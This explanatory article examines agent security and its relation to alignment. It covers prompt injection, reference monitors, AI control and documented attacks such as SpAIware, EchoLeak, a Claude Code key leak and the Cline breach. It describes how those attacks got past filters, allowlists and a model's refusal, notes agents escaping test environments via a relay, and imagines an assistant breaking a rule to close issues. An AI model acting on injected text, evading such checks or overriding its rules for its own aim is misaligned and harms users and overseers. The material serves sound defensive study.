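# Security of AI Agents with Tool Access and Its Relation to Alignment Research

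## What is an AI agent with tool access, and what can go wrong when it acts?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. A tool is any interface through which the agent reads or changes something outside the model, such as a shell (a computer's command line), a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goals. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the loop, in which the model calls one tool after another and each result can change what it does next.

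An AI agent with tool access reads material that strangers wrote and acts with authority that its user gave it. Agent security aims to prevent the harm this combination can cause, and specialists disagree about which field it belongs to. The Frontier Model Forum regards the problems as a new class that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed to handle. Christodorescu and colleagues object that most of the literature comes from the AI field and neglects decades of work in computer security. They want to apply established security principles to agents and see where they fail. Alignment researchers, who study how to build models that try to do what people want, are also interested in these failures.

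Agents spread quickly in 2026. OpenAI released Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, in April 2025 for software developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage data by researchers at OpenAI and three business schools, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people who weren't software developers. More than a tenth of users have three or more Codex agents running at once at some point each week. Personal agents such as OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark read their users' email and do their shopping (MK, *Your AI agent will run your errands*, 2026).

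These jobs come with broad access. A coding agent commonly has a folder of files, a shell and any passwords or keys it can reach. A browsing agent may work in a browser where the user is already logged in to other services, and a personal assistant needs the mailbox and often the calendar. Many people are unwilling to grant this access. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reported in December that, of 1,442 Australian adults surveyed, 26% would consider a personal agent and 51% would not. Half would not let one do any of ten common tasks without checking first.

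### One turn of the loop

For example, a project manager named Nadia might have an assistant that can search and read her email, send messages from her account, and read and edit issues (entries for bugs and tasks) in her team's project tracker. She asks it to find out what a customer wrote about issue 745 and add a summary to the tracker.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent handles a request like this, and Nadia's assistant would work in much the same way. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and Nadia's request. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model uses these to produce new tokens, which form either a final answer or a request to call a tool.

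Here the model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that specifies a mailbox search for "745". The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt. On the next pass the model may output a call to fetch the full text of one email, and on the pass after that, a call to edit the issue. The turn ends when the model produces a message for Nadia instead of another tool call.

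A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and all the text has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one query, counting both input and output. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Until then, each new prompt begins with the previous one, so an email that the assistant opened at the second step is still in the model's input at the twentieth.

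Agents access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside data and software. An MCP server supplies descriptions of its tools, which enter the agent's prompt as instructions from an outside party.

### Instructions and outside material in one stream

Nadia can easily tell her own request from a customer's email, but the model has less information to distinguish them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's words, the results of tools and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of tokens. Developers divide the stream with role tags, special markers that show where each kind of text begins. A tag for tool output is supposed to mean that the model should use the content but never follow instructions in it.

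Models do not follow the tags reliably. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role tag enclosed a piece of text. They used identical text under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only from the tag. They then tested one on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. This case study covered one conversation in one model, but tests on other models also found that the style of the text affected the classification more than its tag did.

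A programmer who uses SQL, the standard database language, can pass commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models offer no such separation, because a model only ever predicts the next token.

The resulting weakness is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it do what an attacker wants. Injection is indirect when the text arrives through a web page, file, message or tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. In a system that only writes text, the damage is a bad recommendation, but an injection could make Nadia's assistant send mail on the attacker's behalf.

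Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent asked to summarise one issue may find that the issue depends on another and decide to read both, which is useful. The agent has changed its task because of text it read, as it would in an injection. The two cases differ in where the text came from and how far the task shifted.

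### Three routes to the same leak

Suppose the log of tool calls shows that the assistant sent a thread of confidential customer emails to a stranger outside the company. This could have happened in at least three ways.

In the first case, the assistant opened an email from an unknown sender while searching the mailbox. The email contained hidden instructions to collect private messages and forward them, and the assistant followed them. The Frontier Model Forum uses a nearly identical example to explain prompt injection, and researchers have made deployed products leak data in similar ways.

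The second case involved no attacker. Nadia asked the assistant to send the thread to Sam, meaning Sam in customer support, but it picked another Sam in her address book, who had once written to ask about a job. The Forum's brief focuses on attackers, but it also recognises the harm an agent can cause by carrying out a harmless request in a way the user did not intend.

In the third history, the model pursues an aim that nobody gave it, without any attacker or misunderstanding. Training rewarded it whenever an issue ended up closed, and it came to pursue closed issues for their own sake. An old comment on issue 745 contains the address of an outside consultant who could probably solve the problem if she saw the customer's emails. The assistant's instructions forbid sending customer mail outside the company, and its reasoning correctly restates the rule. It sends her the thread anyway, to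 get the issue closed.

To sort these cases, we need to know who the agent's principals are. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts when deciding whether an action is allowed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used the term for the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and which is therefore accountable for their use. Nadia and her employer are both principals of her assistant, and her employer may forbid things that she would allow. The sender of the hijacking email is not a principal, although his words reach the model in the same stream as hers.

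A model is aligned if it tries to do what its principals intend, and alignment research aims to produce such models. The definition goes back to Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. By that standard, the assistant that picked the wrong Sam was aligned, and the one that pursued closed issues was not. The hijacked assistant is harder to classify, because if it mistook the attacker's text for Nadia's, it may still have been trying to obey her.

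Christiano conceded that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and knowing the objective that developers used in training is not enough to decide. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. He considered the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome. This imprecision is a practical problem for anyone investigating the leak. The log entry is the same in every case, so telling a mistake from an unwanted aim would take other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its behaviour in repeated trials.

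### Checking the act

Computer security has traditionally classified violations by what was done. Saltzer and Schroeder listed three kinds: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use. They used "unauthorised" to mean contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. Nadia's leak is an unauthorised release in this sense, whichever history is true.

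To prevent it, someone first has to write a security policy that states explicitly which actions and flows of information the system permits. A simple policy for the assistant might let it read all of Nadia's mail, send messages only to addresses inside the company, and edit issues only in her own project. A policy can also be specific to one task. Christodorescu and colleagues sketch one for a request to comment on an issue that the work is finished, which lets the agent reach that issue, write in its comment box, and access nothing else. This is an application of least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task needs.

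A reference monitor checks each requested action against the policy before it happens. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though any of them might write a hostile program. You can picture the policy as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. In Nadia's case, the monitor would sit between the model and the tools. When the model requested a message to an outside address, the monitor would look up the recipient and refuse. This would stop the leak in all three histories, without anyone having to know why the model made the request.

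Anderson required such a mechanism to be tamper-proof, to operate on every request, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Commercial systems of the time did not meet these conditions. One Honeywell operating system suspended its memory checks while working on a user's behalf, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse fully.

The second of these conditions, called complete mediation, is that every protected action passes through the reference monitor. It is easy to violate by accident. If Nadia's monitor inspects outgoing messages but not the tracker, the assistant can still publish the customer's emails by pasting them into an issue that outsiders can read. Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses within reach, has a similar gap. According to Bolin, it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers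 have to enforce their own restrictions. Agents that operate a screen with clicks and keystrokes are also harder to monitor, because a monitor at that level detects a click at some position but has no direct way to determine that the click sends an email.

Saltzer and Schroeder also concluded from complete mediation that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is difficult with an agent. A monitor can verify that a request came from Nadia's assistant, but the tool call alone doesn't show whether the assistant was acting on Nadia's words or a stranger's.

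The last term is the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware and firmware as well as software. For Nadia's assistant, the base includes the operating system, the harness and the monitor. It also includes the model if the only safeguard is a prompt instruction to keep customer mail inside the company.

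Christodorescu and colleagues consider that a poor foundation. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and nobody can prove that a language model will enforce a rule every time. If a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a foundation, and they recommend using deterministic information from outside the model.

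Even when a monitor enforces the policy correctly, the model chooses among the actions the policy permits. If Nadia's policy allows mail to anyone in the company, the model could still send the customer's emails to a colleague who shouldn't see them, and any of the three causes could lead it to do so.

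## How does securing an agent differ from aligning a model?

Nadia's employer could try to prevent the leak by putting a monitor around the assistant, which is a security engineer's job, or by improving the model's aims, which is an alignment researcher's job. The two jobs are easy to tell apart in this example but harder to distinguish in general. People have distinguished them by the intent behind the harm, by whether the concern is worst-case or typical behaviour, by which part of the system matters, and by the standard that defines a failure. The last distinction works best, although the jobs overlap when someone has to write the policy.

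### Intentional and unintentional harm

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent. They define AI safety as the property of an AI system "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, so that its confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. Under these definitions, alignment is part of safety.

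Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to check whether noise has damaged the text. This fails against someone who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her version. The sender then needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key, so an opponent who knows the method still can't forge the code without the key.

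Two of the three explanations for Nadia's leak are easy to classify this way. The hijacking email was an attack, and picking the wrong Sam was an accident. The third, in which the assistant sent the thread to a consultant to get an issue closed, is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the non-malicious failures, which makes it a safety problem, but the model had correctly restated the rule before breaking it.

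*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, also sorts risks by which actor has bad intent, but puts this case on the other side. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake, such as the wrong Sam, has no adversary. This classification depends largely on a broad reading of "knowingly" that includes instinct-like biases a model has absorbed in training.

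Official and corporate accounts of agent security don't follow Lin and colleagues' distinction either. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats an uncompromised model as a security risk if it endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability by pursuing misaligned objectives. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses "rogue actions" for the results of prompt injection and also for an agent emailing the wrong person named Mike. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to NIST from Princeton University, goes further and argues that an agent can be a threat without an attacker or a misaligned aim, because it often produces different outcomes when it repeats a task under identical conditions.

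Intent is still a good guide to what a defence must withstand, as in the checksum example. But it doesn't reliably sort incidents into security and alignment, because people who agree on the facts of the third history still disagree about whether it involved an adversary.

### The worst case and the typical case

Unlike random noise, an attacker searches for the input that does damage. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the difference with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a chance of about 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of being a bad one. At a billion inputs per second, ordinary use would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands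 the program may still be able to find one.

This suggests that security deals with the worst input an attacker can find, while alignment deals with how a model usually behaves. A failure rate that is tolerable for ordinary mail is too high if an attacker can keep trying.

But alignment researchers also worry about rare cases. Shah and colleagues confine their paper to severe harms because, they argue, nobody can wait to see such harms happen before deciding how to address them. Good average behavior is not enough if one action could be catastrophic. A misaligned model's failures also need not be random. The assistant that pursues closed issues would leak mail only when leaking helped to close one, so a test made up of routine requests could miss every leak.

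Security engineers do not prepare every system for the worst imaginable attacker. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, argued in its response to NIST that protection should depend on what an agent can reach. A coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less than an agent that can change a company's live systems. The contrast between worst and typical cases is therefore one of emphasis, and it weakens as agents become able to do serious damage in one step.

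### The model and the system around it

Another proposal is that alignment concerns the model and security concerns the whole system the model is part of. The corresponding safeguards are called model-level and system-level defences. Training and classifiers that screen text are model-level because they depend on how a model behaves, while system-level defences work outside the model and include sandboxes, permission checks and network rules.

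In an influential 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for looking beyond the model to make AI safe. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a request to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They were discussing deliberate misuse, and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agreed that some safeguards belong in the wider system but objected to any blanket rule against placing them in the model.

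Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, bring the argument to agents. Abusive text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it. A tool call such as delete_user(7731) is harmless as a piece of text. Whether the deletion is wrong depends on what the user authorised and on whose instruction led to it. They write auth(*a*) for the authority that an action *a* exercises and *A* for the authority that the user granted, and set three conditions:

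- competence: the action accomplishes what the user intended;
- restraint: auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that the action uses no authority beyond the grant;
- resistance: the action does not obey an adversary.

An action that meets all three has what they call "action alignment". They conclude that training alone cannot produce it, because neither the grant nor the true source of an instruction appears in the text the model reads.

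That conclusion is too strong. Nadia's employer can write its rule about customer mail into the prompt, and in the third history the assistant had read the rule. But a prompt cannot give the model a reliable way to verify a claimed permission, and it cannot force the model to obey, which are good reasons to put a check outside the model. Under Li and Zhao's own definition, though, an outside check is not enough, because a monitor that holds the grant *A* can test for restraint but has no comparable record of what the user intended. Competence therefore still depends largely on the model.

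### A stated policy and a principal's intent

Securing an agent differs most clearly from aligning a model in what counts as failure. A system is insecure if it allows something its security policy forbids, while a model is misaligned if it is not trying to do what its principal intends. Anyone with access can read the policy, but an agent has to infer the intent, and several principals may intend different things.

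Adam Shostack, a specialist in anticipating threats to software, points out in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google’s approach to AI Agents* that Google's paper defines alignment by the user's intent, while Google DeepMind has elsewhere referred to human values and societal goals, or to the developer's intent. He asks whose interests Google's Gemini model is supposed to align with if the travel company Expedia uses it to buy him a ticket. A written policy specifies what is allowed, but someone with the authority to write it must first settle the same disagreement over whose interests count.

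An agent can follow the policy and still do something that its user or the policy's writers did not intend. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. She means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Another agent has no access to email but discovers that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third cannot open the human resources system, so it works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

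According to Anthropic, none of these cases fits the US government's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that occur "without lawful authority" and jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The user granted access to the calendar, and the agent that worked out the salaries had permission to read every document it used.

A security engineer could argue that the calendar example is an ordinary failure of complete mediation. If the employer's policy was that the agent should send no messages, the calendar was an unguarded way to send one. The deleted emails are harder to explain as a security failure. The user had the right to delete them, the agent had the right tool, and the only error was that the agent misread her sentence.

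A policy can also rule out what the user intends. If Nadia asks her assistant to send a customer's email to her private address and her employer forbids this, the monitor will correctly block the request, even though the assistant understood perfectly what she wanted.

The standards differ, so an agent can meet either without the other. In the table, "secured" means a monitor checks every tool call by Nadia's assistant against a policy that keeps customer mail inside the company.

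| | Secured | Not secured |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A stranger's email fools the assistant into forwarding the thread. The monitor refuses the outside address. | The same email fools the assistant, and the thread reaches the stranger. |
| Misaligned | The assistant tries to send the thread to an outside consultant so that the issue will close. The monitor refuses. The assistant can still mark the issue as closed while the bug remains. | The assistant sends the thread to the consultant. No attacker is involved. |

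The aligned row of the table assumes only that a model loyal to Nadia can be wrong about who is speaking, just as a loyal secretary can fall for a forged letter. Some would still deny that an assistant so easily fooled is aligned. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that a perfectly aligned model that always tries to help will follow helpful-sounding instructions from any source. On Christiano's definition, though, a model that obeys everybody is not aligned with Nadia in particular.

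The forged letter also shows why prompt injection is hard to classify as either a security problem or an alignment problem. The attacker gives the model a claim or an instruction, and the attack succeeds if the model acts on it, so better judgement about what Nadia would want is a defence. Lin and colleagues, who classify prompt injection as a security problem, acknowledge that a model made too trusting by misaligned objectives is easier to inject. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which attacked agents in simulated workplaces, found that the software around a model could reduce successful attacks but could not replace the model's own alignment.

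In the misaligned row, the model is the attacker, so a monitor that stops the assistant from emailing the consultant also has to withstand whatever the assistant tries next. Shah and colleagues' first line of defence is to train an aligned model. In case that fails, their second line limits the harm by treating the AI as an untrusted insider and using access control and monitoring. Alignment researchers call this second line AI control, and they took much of it from computer security.

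### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu et al., 2026) proposes treating every model this way, whether or not anyone suspects it of misalignment. An operating system checks a program's requests in the same way whether the program is faulty, hijacked or malicious, and the paper proposes that a reference monitor do the same for a model's tool calls. The aim is to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". If the monitor blocks a forbidden action before it happens, no security violation has occurred, whatever the model was trying to do.

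This stance makes no assumption about whether the model has misaligned aims or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted in it. A well-behaved model makes the system easier to defend, but the argument for the system's security must not rely on good behaviour alone. Defenders instead trust the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor, which must withstand attacks by the model as well as by outsiders. Agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in 2026 did so partly through a shared software service that could make outside connections on their behalf.

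If the trusted parts work, an employer can replace the model without redoing the security argument. Forbidding another action also cannot re-allow one that the policy already excluded, as long as enforcement is correct and the policy language keeps its meaning. Training offers no such assurance, and Li and Zhao describe models that became less safe after training meant to defend them.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) gives a small demonstration with agents that request digital signatures for files. Before the agent reads any untrusted material, the operator commits to the exact effect of the action, in this case by recording a fingerprint of the correct file. A component outside the model then compares the agent's request with that record and ignores the agent's explanation. Attacks on three models succeeded between 14.6% and 22.9% of the time without the check,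 and none succeeded with it. The study left a strongly safety-tuned model out of the combined result because its alignment already served the same purpose as the outside check. It still advised against depending on alignment, which varies between versions and which fine-tuning can remove.

File signing suits this method unusually well because the operator knows the right answer in advance and can record it exactly. The same approach could fix a payment's amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. It would not help much with Nadia's request for a summary of a customer's email, since she could not specify the correct summary without writing it herself.

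Christodorescu and colleagues explicitly do not try to remove deception or hallucination from models, and they set aside existential risk. The assistant can also still do harm through actions the policy permits, such as sending a customer's emails to the wrong colleague. Bhattarai and Vu propose a similar design that promises only authorisation security, which means that no forbidden action takes place. They distinguish this from overall safety, which means that no harmful outcome occurs.

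The policy may also misstate what people want. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the policy should ideally agree with the ordinary-language instructions on every decision in every situation the agent could reach. They see no way to check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous and a term like "sensitive" depends on context. Software can translate Nadia's request into a formal policy, but existing systems usually use a language model for this and do not verify the result. If the model misunderstands her, the monitor will enforce the wrong policy. The problem of working out what a principal intends therefore reappears inside the trusted part of the system.

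Díaz and colleagues recommend combining fixed rules with a model's judgement. Fixed rules can't account for the context of varied tasks and can block useful work, while a model's judgement comes without firm guarantees. Combining them makes sense for an agent like Nadia's, because it is easy to write a rule against outside recipients but hard to write one that picks the right colleague.

### Is alignment itself a security problem?

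Some alignment researchers think that all of alignment, including training, calls for the habits of computer security. The idea starts with the security specialist Bruce Schneier, whose *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008) recalls a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address written on the card.

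Yudkowsky's dialogue divides this mindset in two. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is removing assumptions from the argument that the system is safe. A programmer with ordinary paranoia encrypts the password file and hides the key. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, which can confirm a correct password but is impractical to reverse. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will read the file.

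He thinks the same discipline applies to advanced AI because the danger comes from optimisation, with or without an enemy. Any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered, and a capable AI looking for ways to reach a goal is such a process. Designers should therefore build the AI to stop after a set amount of self-improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it could improve. They should also never let it run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect the search to fail. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the mindset matters most for systems too new to have established practices.

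Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejects the comparison for the part of alignment that consists of training a model to have good values. Attackers adapt, so a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, and no attacker in this process studies the developer's safeguards to defeat them. A training technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time therefore keeps its success rate, and Pope regards it as close to a full solution.

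Pope also doubts that intuitions about secure software carry over to machine learning. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some models with little loss of performance, while reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it. He thinks an AI can have good values without being immune to every hostile input. Any decent person might act badly under torture, and it matters more that people try to avoid being in that position. He accepts that users attack deployed models and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. But he sees the task as avoiding the creation of such an AI, and he does not think the possibility of failure makes the training process hostile.

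Defenders of the security mindset can accept that training has no hostile intentions but still object that it searches through a vast number of possible models for one that scores well, and that the model it finds may be capable of working against its makers. Developers choose the objective and the data before they know what model will result, so they need to ask beforehand how the choice could go wrong. The disagreement is then about how many of the objectives and datasets developers might plausibly choose would produce an aligned model. Yudkowsky's side thinks very few would. Pope thinks an aligned model is much easier to get, partly because models pretrained on large amounts of text already tend to generalise sensibly from limited instructions.

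The 99% figure also needs careful reading because it is a success rate for training attempts, not for individual actions. A developer may train one model and run it in millions of assistants. If that training attempt was the one in a hundred that failed, every copy would have the same flaw. The harm would depend on whether anyone noticed the flaw before release and on what the copies had permission to do.

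The two sides agree more than they appear to about an agent that reads strangers' email. Both regard the strangers as possible adversaries, and both would regard a misaligned model the same way.

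## What do attacks on deployed agents have in common?

In the best-documented attacks on agents in real use, an agent read something a stranger had written and then used its owner's access on the stranger's behalf. Most of these attacks were demonstrations by security researchers, who reported the flaws to the vendors. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code to determine which established security principles each product had violated. They argue that mechanisms built on those principles would eliminate a large fraction of attacks if researchers can overcome the remaining obstacles.

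### Eleven attacks and five principles

All eleven attacks used prompt injection, but the results varied. The coding agent Devin exposed its entire file system at a public web address. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, leaked secret keys after reading a ticket in a bug tracker. Amp, another coding agent, edited its own settings file so that an attacker's commands would run without approval. An agent that operated a computer through its screen copied a command from a web page into a terminal and ran it, falling for a trick criminals already use on people.

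Christodorescu and colleagues marked each attack against five principles in a table and described the violations in the text. The table and text differ slightly, so the last two columns below give both counts.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks marked in their table | Attacks where their description names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
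| Least privilege | A component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | Every protected action passes through a check | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | An attacker cannot alter the parts that enforce the policy | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 | 1 |

The table and the descriptions differ for three attacks. The description of an attack on ChatGPT's memory includes a least-privilege failure that the table omits. For Cursor, the description adds failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance. For ChatGPT's browsing agent, Operator, the table marks the human weak link, but the description of the violation mentions only information flow.

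These discrepancies are small, but the marks clearly depend on judgement. One of the two marks for the human weak link is for the copied command, which fooled only the agent. The Cursor attack has no such mark, even though it worked only if a developer had turned off confirmation prompts.

The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is less informative than it looks. Christodorescu and colleagues define the principle in terms of sensitive data leaking out, but they mark one of the Devin cases as a violation because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin. They also mark the Amp attack, although its result was that the attacker could run commands. If accepting instructions from an unknown origin counts as a bad information flow, every successful indirect prompt injection violates the principle by definition, and a sample made up entirely of such attacks is certain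 to get a perfect score.

### Two leaks past existing checks

ChatGPT can save facts about a user as "memories" and use them in later conversations. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows how an attacker could abuse this feature. Rehberger, a security researcher who co-wrote the eleven-attack analysis, had ChatGPT read a web page whose hidden instructions made it save a malicious memory. The memory was then part of every new conversation, and the macOS app kept sending the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server in the URL of an invisible image.

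The attack got past two boundaries. Text from a website could enter storage that ChatGPT treated as trusted in later conversations, and the app would contact any server to load an image. OpenAI already had a check for the second problem, a service introduced in December 2023 that tested whether an address was safe to load, but each version of ChatGPT had to call the service itself. The web version did, but the iPhone app did not, and neither did the new macOS and Android apps released in 2024. This looks like a clear failure of complete mediation, although Christodorescu and colleagues do not mark it as one.

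OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 by blocking the route by which data left it, but websites could still plant memories. Rehberger had reported this in May, and he writes that OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. A month later he sent OpenAI a demonstration that used planted memories to steal conversations. The distinction between safety and security mattered in practice here, because the same flaw looked like a source of bad answers in the first report and like spyware in the second.

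The other leak involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It normally asks the user before running a shell command, but Anthropic had exempted a list of commands it considered harmless, including some that contact other computers and can send data out. Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* how instructions hidden in a source file made the agent read a secret key and send it to a server he controlled, without asking the user for permission. The model refused his first, direct attempts but complied after he disguised his goal.

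The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Rehberger proposed taking the network commands off the list. He reported the flaw on May 26, 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by June 6.

Similar mistakes have happened since. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026) records another leak through Claude Code, this time because its web-reading tool had pre-approved the domain of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found that attackers could run commands on a developer's machine through the configuration files of a project the developer opened. This resembles the Amp case, in which an attacker could reach the settings meant to restrain the agent.

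### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. One of the eleven attacks had already stolen data from it, but it required the user to click a link. EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025, needed no click. An outsider sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot put sensitive information into the address of an image. The browser sent this information out when it tried to load the image.

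*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past several safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections but missed this one because the email was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in 2026 used a similar relay.

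The attack got past the classifier, which relied on a model's judgement, and also past the link filter and the list of domains, which were fixed rules. Such deterministic checks are a strong defence only if they cover every route an attack could take. That is difficult because the routes include every way to format a link and every feature of every approved service.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said no customers had been affected. Ravia knew of no setting that customers' administrators could have used to stop the attack.

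Ravia regards EchoLeak as a violation of least privilege, because an email from outside the organisation should not be able to direct what happens to data from inside it. This states the goal well but does not tell Microsoft how to reach it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) suggest in *EchoLeak* that outside text be enclosed in tags and the model instructed never to follow commands inside them. The experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that a model would reliably ignore those commands. Microsoft could also keep outside email away from Copilot altogether. This would work, but an employee like Nadia could no longer ask Copilot what a customer had written.

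Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had already seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products. He attributes it to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This account is simpler than the five principles, and a company can apply it before an attack by listing what its agent can read and where it can write. It fits the leaks among the eleven cases well, but fits less well when the attacker wants to run commands, as with Amp and the copied terminal command. It also classes nearly every useful email assistant, including Nadia's, as unsafe, without indicating which of the three abilities to give up.

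SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions an attack in August 2026 that made Copilot leak again, revealing a password.

### The Cline theft

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, suffered a real attack, not just a demonstration. In December 2025 Cline set up an AI agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

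Cline let the agent read the code but not change it. However, the agent shared temporary storage with the job that built new releases every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there for the release job to load, and that job had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

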